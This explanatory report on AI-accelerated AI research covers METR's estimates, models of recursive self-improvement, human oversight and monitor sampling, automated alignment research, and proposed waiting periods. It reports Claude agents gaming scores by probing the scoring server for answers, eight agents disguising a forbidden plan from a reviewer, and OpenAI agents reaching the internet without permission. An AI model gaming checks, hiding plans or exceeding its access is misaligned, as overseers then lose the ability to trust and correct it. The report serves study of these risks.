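Claude is much better at reaching a research goal than at choosing one. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. The code must still pass checks that its results are correct. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

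The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a 52-fold speed-up doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more reliable, since they all started from the same code. But people had set the goal and the measure of success in advance, and a program could check every attempt. Self-teaching has worked best under these conditions since AlphaGo Zero.

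To test models' judgement, Anthropic looked at real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave various models only the work up to that point and asked each to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were rated better 51% of the time, and in April 2026 those from Mythos Preview were rated better 64% of the time.

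This result is less impressive than it sounds because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. That low score is also evidence that the judge didn't simply prefer whatever an AI had written.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of when researchers should follow Claude's suggestion over their own choice. If researchers choose badly in a share *e* of these decisions, Claude's suggestion is better in a share 0.64*e* + 0.20(1 − *e*) of them, which is more than half only if *e* is above 68%. Researchers who get even a third of these decisions right would therefore do about as well or better by keeping the choice. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but it shows that a score of 64% is far from a reason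 to hand over control.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from a wide range of occupations. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Users with more expertise got more work out of Claude per instruction. Even when Claude agents ran an alignment research project largely by themselves, people chose the problem and the scoring rule.

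### OpenAI's agent-workdays

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. Before June, its agents had run for less time in total than its people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing per day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts 3.1 agent-workdays to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, including the time of "subagents" that other agents start. The figure therefore measures running time, not results. Four agents that spend two hours each on the same failed repair add a full workday to the total, far more than one agent that finds the fault in ten minutes.

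OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task its researchers gave to agents would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent succeeded. Over the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This is the best evidence from either company that researchers still actively steer the work. But the measure doesn't distinguish a one-line hint from help that saved the task, leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and combines recent models with older ones that probably needed more help.

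The company also sorted its agents' text by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This is only weak evidence that people do the planning, because planning takes few words whoever does it. A decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence, while the code for the project may run to thousands of lines.

The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown. Perhaps the most convincing sign of change is that researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions.

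### METR's estimate of the pace

None of these figures measures how fast the models themselves are improving. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, has made an outside estimate of that. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

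METR plotted the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three recent unreleased ones. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

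Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. METR confidently ruled out one of these, growth in the computing power used for training. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these could have started the speed-up, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

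Outsiders can't check that 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

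In August, Anthropic said in its risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's estimate can be consistent with this because it compares this year's pace with last year's, not with the pace without AI. Suppose last year's pace was 1 and this year's is 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The true figure would be somewhat higher, since AI was already helping a year ago.

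The choice of baseline matters in practice because Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

### Why people may limit the speed

The jump from 8 or 45 times as much code to 2 times as much progress is the kind of gap that Amdahl's law predicts. If a share *p* of the work runs *k* times faster and the rest keeps its old speed, the whole runs faster by a factor of:

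1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Anthropic considers a future in which people spend their time setting directions, a single-digit percentage of the work. If people keep 5% of the work and AI does the other 95% at 50 times the old speed, a project that used to take 100 hours would take 5 hours of human work and 1.9 hours of AI work. The total of 6.9 hours would make the project about 14.5 times as fast. Even if the AI's part took no time, the 5 hours of human work would limit the project to 20 times its old speed.

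People would then account for 72% of the time, although they do only 5% of the original work. If the company doubled the speed of its AI again, its overall speed would rise from 14.5 to 16.8 times the original. Halving the time people spend would instead raise it to 22.7 times. The faster the AI becomes, the more a company can gain by cutting back human review, even if the review is as useful as before.

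Computing power, as well as people, can limit the pace of AI research. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them if an AI designed it, though a clever design may need fewer. OpenAI expects that computing power may become a more important limit as others disappear.

### When progress feeds back into research

Amdahl's law takes the speed of the AI as given. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), each advance also makes the next round of research faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models of this process predict many years of progress compressed into months. Whether that happens depends on two opposing effects, which a simple growth model can show:

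*g* = *c* · *A*^(*s* − *d*)

Here *A* is the AI's ability, which starts at 1, *g* is the growth rate of *A*, and *c* is the initial value of *g*. Each doubling of *A* multiplies research speed by 2^*s*. It also multiplies the work needed for the next doubling by 2^*d*, because research gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas.

Growth accelerates only if *s* is greater than *d*. If they are equal, ability doubles at regular intervals. If *d* is greater, progress slows even when AI does all the research, so full automation alone is not enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

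Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling makes AI work twice as fast (*s* = 1), and each takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before (*d* is about 0.58). The table shows the length of each doubling in months, first with AI doing everything and then with people doing 5% of the original work at their old speed. Research speed changes only at the end of each doubling, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

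| Doubling | AI does everything | People keep 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 3rd | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| 4th | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 5th | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 6th | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| 7th | 2.1 | 8.9 |

If AI did all the work, the doublings would get shorter so quickly that, under the formula, infinitely many would occur within four years. That can't happen, so some limit the model leaves out, such as chip supply, would have to slow progress. If people still did 5% of the work, progress would speed up for the first five doublings and then slow.

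A small human role would thus slow the early stages of recursive self-improvement only a little, but the later stages a lot. This holds only while the human share of the work stays fixed. If people go from reviewing every change to reviewing one in ten, they slow the process less, but the company can still truthfully say that people review its AI's work.

### Has the feedback started?

METR saw no significant bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic adds that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven. METR (2026) said in July that trends in capability lag behind research, because nobody sees a gain until a finished model has it. The scores from October partly reflect research that people and AI did months before.

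A lasting feedback loop should make the trend line keep getting steeper, but METR's estimate of 1.9 describes a single change around October 2025, when the line became about twice as steep. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were included. The growth model predicts a rise if *s* is greater than *d*, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

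Progress also nearly doubled in speed once before, when AI was doing little of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. A new training method can evidently speed up progress that much, and METR's argument that the current speedup has a different cause rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

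METR itself cautioned that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" ones, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It also cautioned that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster. People who look only at public models can still argue that the trend jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise did not change.

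Staff surveys are weaker evidence of AI's contribution to research than their figures suggest. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research employees estimated how much more they could produce with Mythos Preview than without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. By autumn, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower, and METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions like these accurately.

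Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim literally, to mean a benefit equal to every employee doing everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast, and considers that very unlikely. But the survey was about output on each person's own projects, which is easier to increase than the company's progress. If a tool made people 12 times faster at 55% of the research process and had no effect on the rest, the whole process would run only about twice as fast. A reported 12-fold speedup could therefore be accurate and still be compatible with METR's figure of 2.

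Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to use Anthropic's code output to estimate the productivity gain instead. He argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that researchers producing eight times as much code are more than twice as productive. He adds that some of his colleagues disagree. His reasoning is that if every line of code required a fixed amount of thinking, researchers wouldn't have time to produce eight times as much. They must therefore be using code in place of some of the thinking, for example by running ten experiments instead of working out which one to run.

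A commenter replying to Kwa objected that extra code may bring little extra insight. The commenter's team could test more product ideas than before, but found good ones about as often. This is a serious problem for inferring progress from the amount of code, and a reason to give more weight to METR's benchmark scores, which at least measure the finished models.

The sceptics' case has weakened somewhat. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. AI is now probably speeding up research at Anthropic by a meaningful amount, but the evidence is still too thin to show that each improvement is making the next one come sooner.

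### Control or approval

At AL4, the level Claude has reached on about a quarter of the work, a person supervises. How much this protects people depends on what the supervisor can find out. Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares the problem to a bail decision in which an AI system labels someone "high-risk" without giving clear reasons, and asks whether the judge will ever go against it. If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to resist a superhuman AI that argues for an even more capable successor.

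If a bail judge always follows the label, replacing the judge with the label would change no decisions, even though the judge formally makes them. Approval gives a person control only if they can discover that a proposal is bad and then stop it. A bail judge has evidence besides the label, such as the case file and the defendant's account, but the person who approves a successor AI may have only tests and reports that other AI systems produced.

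By this standard people still have some real control. OpenAI's researchers step in often, and Anthropic's researchers frequently choose better next steps than Claude would. In 2026 both companies also stopped training runs after staff saw something wrong. But Anthropic reports that its staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less and less for a year, even on the most open-ended tasks. Claude's improvement probably explains much of this, but the correction rate would also fall if reviewers had stopped looking closely.

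People directly see little of what Anthropic's agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

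That may be a sensible use of people's attention, but human control then depends on whether the automatic systems pick the right 50. Companies could test this by planting transcripts and proposals with known faults, then counting how many reach a person and how many that person rejects. Reviewers are exercising control if they catch 18 of 20 planted faults, but not if they follow the label and approve all 20.

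Faster research makes human control harder to keep. Rodriguez points out that each new model arrives sooner, which leaves less time to verify it before it helps build the next. Conitzer doubts that people could stay in the loop once recursive self-improvement takes off, even if the AI tried to help them, because the process would move too fast and the judgements they would have to make would be too complex.

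### Three futures and a forecast

Anthropic describes three ways AI development could go. In the first, the trend stalls because returns diminish, good research judgement doesn't emerge from more data and computing power, or chips and energy run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off yet. In the second, AI does most of the development while people keep setting directions and judging results, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks development is probably heading this way. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, the supply of computing power sets the pace, and people move mostly to oversight and verification.

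In the growth model, progress stalls if research gets harder faster than AI improves. If people keep a fixed share of the work, progress speeds up at first but is then limited by how much they can do, as in the right-hand column of the table. Progress can keep accelerating only if people give up that share and *s* stays above *d*.

Anthropic argues that AI can make research much faster without having great judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Conitzer gives a small example of AI doing such routine work. He gave an ordinary chatbot a single general instruction to train a language model from scratch, and it did so without further help, then tried ways to improve the result. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions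 to training on its own.

Futu reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, wrote in May 2026 that he saw a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement (RSI) by the end of 2028. OpenAI says it has already built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz calculates that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full RSI less than a year away, though he lists several ways it could be wrong. The extrapolation assumes that the feedback has started and will continue, which METR's data can't yet establish.

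These forecasts also depend on what counts as RSI. At a meeting in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list when it would make sense to go ahead with RSI, and its members soon found that they meant different processes by the term. AI already makes some steps in building a model much faster, while people do the rest. A harder case is an AI that does all the work while people only supply more hardware and approve each step. Full RSI by Anthropic's definition involves no people, so requiring a human signature might be enough to keep this case from counting. If the people who sign can't understand what they are approving, their signatures would do little to reduce the risk.

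## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: AI working on how to supervise AI

If AI systems are going to do most AI research, they could also do the research on keeping AI under control. OpenAI proposed this in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had co-led it, moved to Anthropic. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu, Leike and two colleagues tested the idea in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, giving copies of Claude an open problem in alignment to work on for five days.

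### A weak teacher and a strong student

The problem was whether a weak model can train a stronger one without reducing it to the weak model's level. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a superintelligence. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its teacher.

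A student can outdo its teacher because it already knows a lot, and the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to do. Suppose a teacher marks 100 sums as right or wrong and makes 20 mistakes at random. A student that can add will find that "is the sum correct?" explains the marks better than any other simple rule, and may follow that rule even where the teacher was wrong. But if the teacher always marks long sums as wrong, the student can learn that habit instead. People's mistakes in judging AI are often systematic in this way. For example, they tend to favor answers that flatter them.

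The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak teacher's own score, and the ceiling is the score the strong student reaches when trained on correct answers. If the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80, recovering 23% of the gap means a score of 64.6, and recovering 97% means 79.4.

Calculating the ceiling requires the correct answers. Having them makes the problem easy for a program to grade, but it is also the biggest difference from the real problem, since nobody will have an answer key for a superintelligence's hardest work.

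### Nine copies of Claude

The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two human researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these recovered 23% of the gap.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own sandbox, a forum for sharing findings, a place to store code, and a server that scored its predictions. They recovered 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

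The agents designed the experiments themselves. Wen and colleagues describe some of their methods:

| Method | How it works | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | Favours labels that match a true/false signal inside the student, then adjusts the student until its answers are confident and don't depend on which option comes first | 93% |
| Label correction | Estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of question and combines its label with the student's own opinion | 78% |
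| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal picture of the data | 75% |
| Two-stage training | Starts with the labels the teacher is most confident about, then adds the rest | 68% |

Label correction weighs the student's initial prediction against the teacher's accuracy. Suppose the student initially gives answer A a 70% probability, while the teacher's label is B and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such questions. The probability of A is then 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 61%, so the method changes the label to A. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the probability of A would be only 21%, and the label would stay B.

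People still chose the problem, built the datasets and defined the score. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the human researchers. More detailed guidance hurt performance. Agents given a fixed sequence of steps rushed into full experiments, whereas agents without one tried small tests first.

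The comparison with the human researchers favored the agents. Two people spent a week, perhaps 100 hours in total, tuning known methods. The agents had eight times as long and could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like practice material, so 97% is probably an overestimate of how good the methods are.

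### Gaming the score

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On a mathematics task that required the student to judge whether a solution was right, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct and told the student to choose that answer. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Both tricks bypassed the teacher, so they provided no evidence about how a weak model can supervise a strong one.

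Other agents extracted the answers from the scoring server. An agent changed its prediction for only one question and checked whether the score rose. If it did, the new answer was correct. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Some also trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, kept the luckiest result, and used it to train the next model.

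After the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. On mathematics and coding, some hacks even passed a test on harder or unfamiliar questions, a standard way to detect them. Wen and colleagues therefore developed methods only on the chat task, which was harder to game. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacks.

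### Moving the methods to larger models

A method that works only on the data it was developed on is of little use for supervising a superintelligence. The agents' best method did well on two new kinds of task, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but according to the technical write-up it was label correction, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. The trial is therefore a weaker test of the agents' best work than the summary suggests.

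Wen and colleagues blame the student's opinions, which were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. In the example above, if the student gave A only a 52% probability, taking the teacher's label into account would lower it to 42%, and the label would stay B. They suspect they elicited the student's opinions badly, by asking for a single-letter answer with no reasoning. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

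A follow-up in August had more success with a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude agents to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them against several benchmarks for each fault. A method that improved two benchmarks but not a third scored zero, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting one test. The agents closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

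The agents beat the proposals of 28 experienced safety researchers, but the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per fault, so luck inflates it somewhat.

The most relevant part of the study reversed the roles, with Claude Sonnet 5 trying to fix the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

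This is the best evidence so far that a weaker model can help align a stronger one at commercial scale. However, the two models scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the gap between people and a superintelligence would be far larger. Sonnet 5 could also try more than 50 solutions against the same automated audit that produced the final score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning (RL) on other tasks, the stage at which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had learned to cheat.

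### Why the companies want this

Anthropic's main argument is that safety research has to keep pace with the work that makes models more capable, which AI is already speeding up. If people do all the alignment research by hand, it will fall further behind. There are also more promising directions than people to pursue them. Researchers who work on well-defined problems have less time for the vaguer ones that most need human judgement, so Wen and colleagues want to hand the well-defined ones to AI.

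OpenAI proposed addressing the limits of human feedback with an automated researcher about as capable as a person, which could look for better ways to supervise AI while people could still check its work.

Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments could make up for Claude's weaker research judgement, though people would then have to make sure the experiments measure the right thing. It also hopes for a feedback loop in which the agents find a method of weak-to-strong training that works across many fields, and Anthropic then uses it to train agents for research that no program can grade.

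### Research that looks right

The most detailed case against relying on this plan comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if the agents aren't "scheming", meaning secretly pursuing a hidden goal.

For each new model, the plan has to produce an accurate "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming. Some of the work behind this estimate has no clear standard of success. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on the right answer, such as whether a proof is valid, and "fuzzy" if they can't. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. The problem is fuzzy tasks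 on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

One such task is judging how well test results predict what a powerful model would do if it could cause a catastrophe. Developers can't put the model in that position to find out, so they test its honesty in staged situations, look at its internal activity or study weaker models.

Combining the evidence is another. Suppose people initially think a model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten studies each make "not scheming" twice as likely relative to "scheming". If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming are 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, and so provide only as much evidence as one study, the probability is about 33%. Treating them as independent would then make the conclusion badly overconfident, even if each study were correct.

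Human research has these problems too. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI-generated research would be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss.
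- Agents make mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which tells the model being tested what the test is for.
- Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a hundred agents may provide far less independent evidence than a hundred people.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers may have to rush, and the links between studies become harder to trace.
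- A solution for superintelligence may rely on concepts that people can't follow at all.

The first reason needs qualifying, because removing visible errors is mostly good. Suppose a set of studies contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 86 errors and miss about 14. If training removes 90% of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones, reviewers miss only about 9, so the research has improved. But they now catch about half of the errors instead of 86%, and because they find so few, they may conclude that the work is nearly perfect. If training also turns some obvious errors into subtle ones, as it did when models learned to write wrong answers that looked right, the research could get worse while appearing to improve.

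Alignment researchers may discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after a misaligned system is in use, whereas in physics later experiments usually expose a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think agents have to do the fuzzy work well the first time, and they find gaps in both of the main ways to train them for it. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over, but they can't confirm that it has unless they can grade the real task. They could also split a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate does, but some of the pieces will still need judgement, and existing methods have no good way to recombine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

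Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply that their study is comparatively safe because it tests fixes against a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgement. That is a fair defence of automating work on known, measurable faults, but it doesn't answer the objection to automating all alignment research, since someone still has to decide whether a good benchmark score means that a model is safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also warn that new or rare faults have no benchmarks, and that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because some faults appear only after days of work, so each experiment would take far longer than their 30-minute training runs.

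Bowkis and colleagues leave out deliberate sabotage to show that their argument doesn't need it, but real developers have to account for it. In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic warned that misaligned behaviour by its own models could undermine its safety research, and that models used to assess other models had themselves misbehaved, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. In the August study, a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The reviewer, the monitor and the agents were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they could easily have shared blind spots.

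### The last piece of alignment work

Conitzer calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms. Once people build the automated researcher, start recursive self-improvement (RSI) and stop being involved, the combined system they leave running is either aligned with humanity or it isn't. Building it is therefore the last alignment work people do, and it has to succeed. He allows one possible exception, a system that consults faithful simulations of people, but nobody can build those. An imperfect simulation would be a learned model of what people want, which is what developers are already trying to get right.

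He also doubts that people can do this last piece well without a clear idea of what the resulting AI would be like. It might be a much stronger version of today's systems, or it might understand the world in ways people can't grasp. He compares asking people for feedback in the second case to asking a dog whether its owners should move to Japan or Turkey. Still, he thinks some automated alignment research would be better than nothing if RSI goes ahead.

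Conitzer's objection has much less force if people hand work over to AI in stages and keep doing part of it themselves. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people first satisfy themselves that an initial agent, Agent 0, isn't scheming. Agent 0 then helps them assess Agent 1, which is only a little more capable. If the evidence is good enough, Agent 1 joins the work and helps assess Agent 2. People delegate more at each stage, but they can stop at any point.

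Small steps keep each agent close in capability to the one it assesses, but don't keep people close to either. After ten steps, Agent 9 may understand Agent 10 quite well, while people have to trust most of what Agent 9 reports. An error in the assessment of Agent 3 could also affect every later assessment, because Agent 3 helps produce the evidence about Agent 4.

The plan therefore depends on checks that don't rely on the agents' own account. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several that researchers could try now. One is to give agents the notes from a finished research project they haven't seen and compare their conclusions with the known results. Another is to have one team hide errors in a set of papers while a second team, with AI help, looks for them. If reviewers found fewer of the hidden errors with each new generation of agents, that would be a good reason to stop. Finding all of them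 would be weaker evidence of safety, because the errors in an agent's real work may be unlike any a team would think to plant.

### What outsiders can judge today

In August 2026, Anthropic published a safety assessment of this kind for current models. *Risk Report* (2026) argues in eight claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and tests of the models themselves. These are partly independent, but a model that recognised tests and behaved differently in them would weaken several at once, a possibility the report lists among its limitations. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

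In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

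The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions. In November, METR reviewed a different part of the report with much more access to internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

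Better access can't make up for missing methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught models to do well on those benchmarks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them. But the small-steps plan needs an accurate probability that the next model is safe, which a ranking doesn't provide.

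METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic also gets weaker with each new agent, because each is more capable than the last. For later models, people would need evidence about their goals or about safeguards that work even if those goals are bad. Jurkovic and colleagues found both kinds of evidence inadequate for the models of July 2026.

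## Rules that would keep people in the loop: waiting periods, thresholds and bans

Better evidence about new models will take time to collect, and a company may use each model to develop its successor before anyone has that evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to guarantee some of that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI, including a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

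Other proposals would limit how capable models may become, require a person's approval for each improvement, or forbid superintelligence altogether.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a range of activities. At one end, companies have used AI for years to do routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. Full RSI is at the other end. He thinks AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon, and he considers it dangerous for any company to attempt. Lawmakers have to draw a line somewhere between the two.

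Dario Amodei suggests a waiting period. For perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. Häggström (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

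Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei's view that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. He says the number of days may grow, and calls the rule an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

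Fourteen days is enough for many tests, but some faults take longer to find. At OpenAI, for example, more than a month passed between the first sign that the agents were accessing the internet without permission and the attack on Hugging Face.

A waiting period also needs someone with the power to act on the test results. Otherwise, a model that fails would still join the research when the period ends. Amodei's other principles would provide for this. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and government or licensed testers could block training or internal use as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and models that exceeded certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, the company decides what happens after the 14-day wait.

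### How many generations fit in a year

The effect of a wait depends on how long it takes to build a model. Suppose people and the newest permitted model need *b* days to design and train a successor, which then has to wait *w* days before it can join the research. If each model helps to build the next, the number of generations in a year is at most:

365 / (*b* + *w*)

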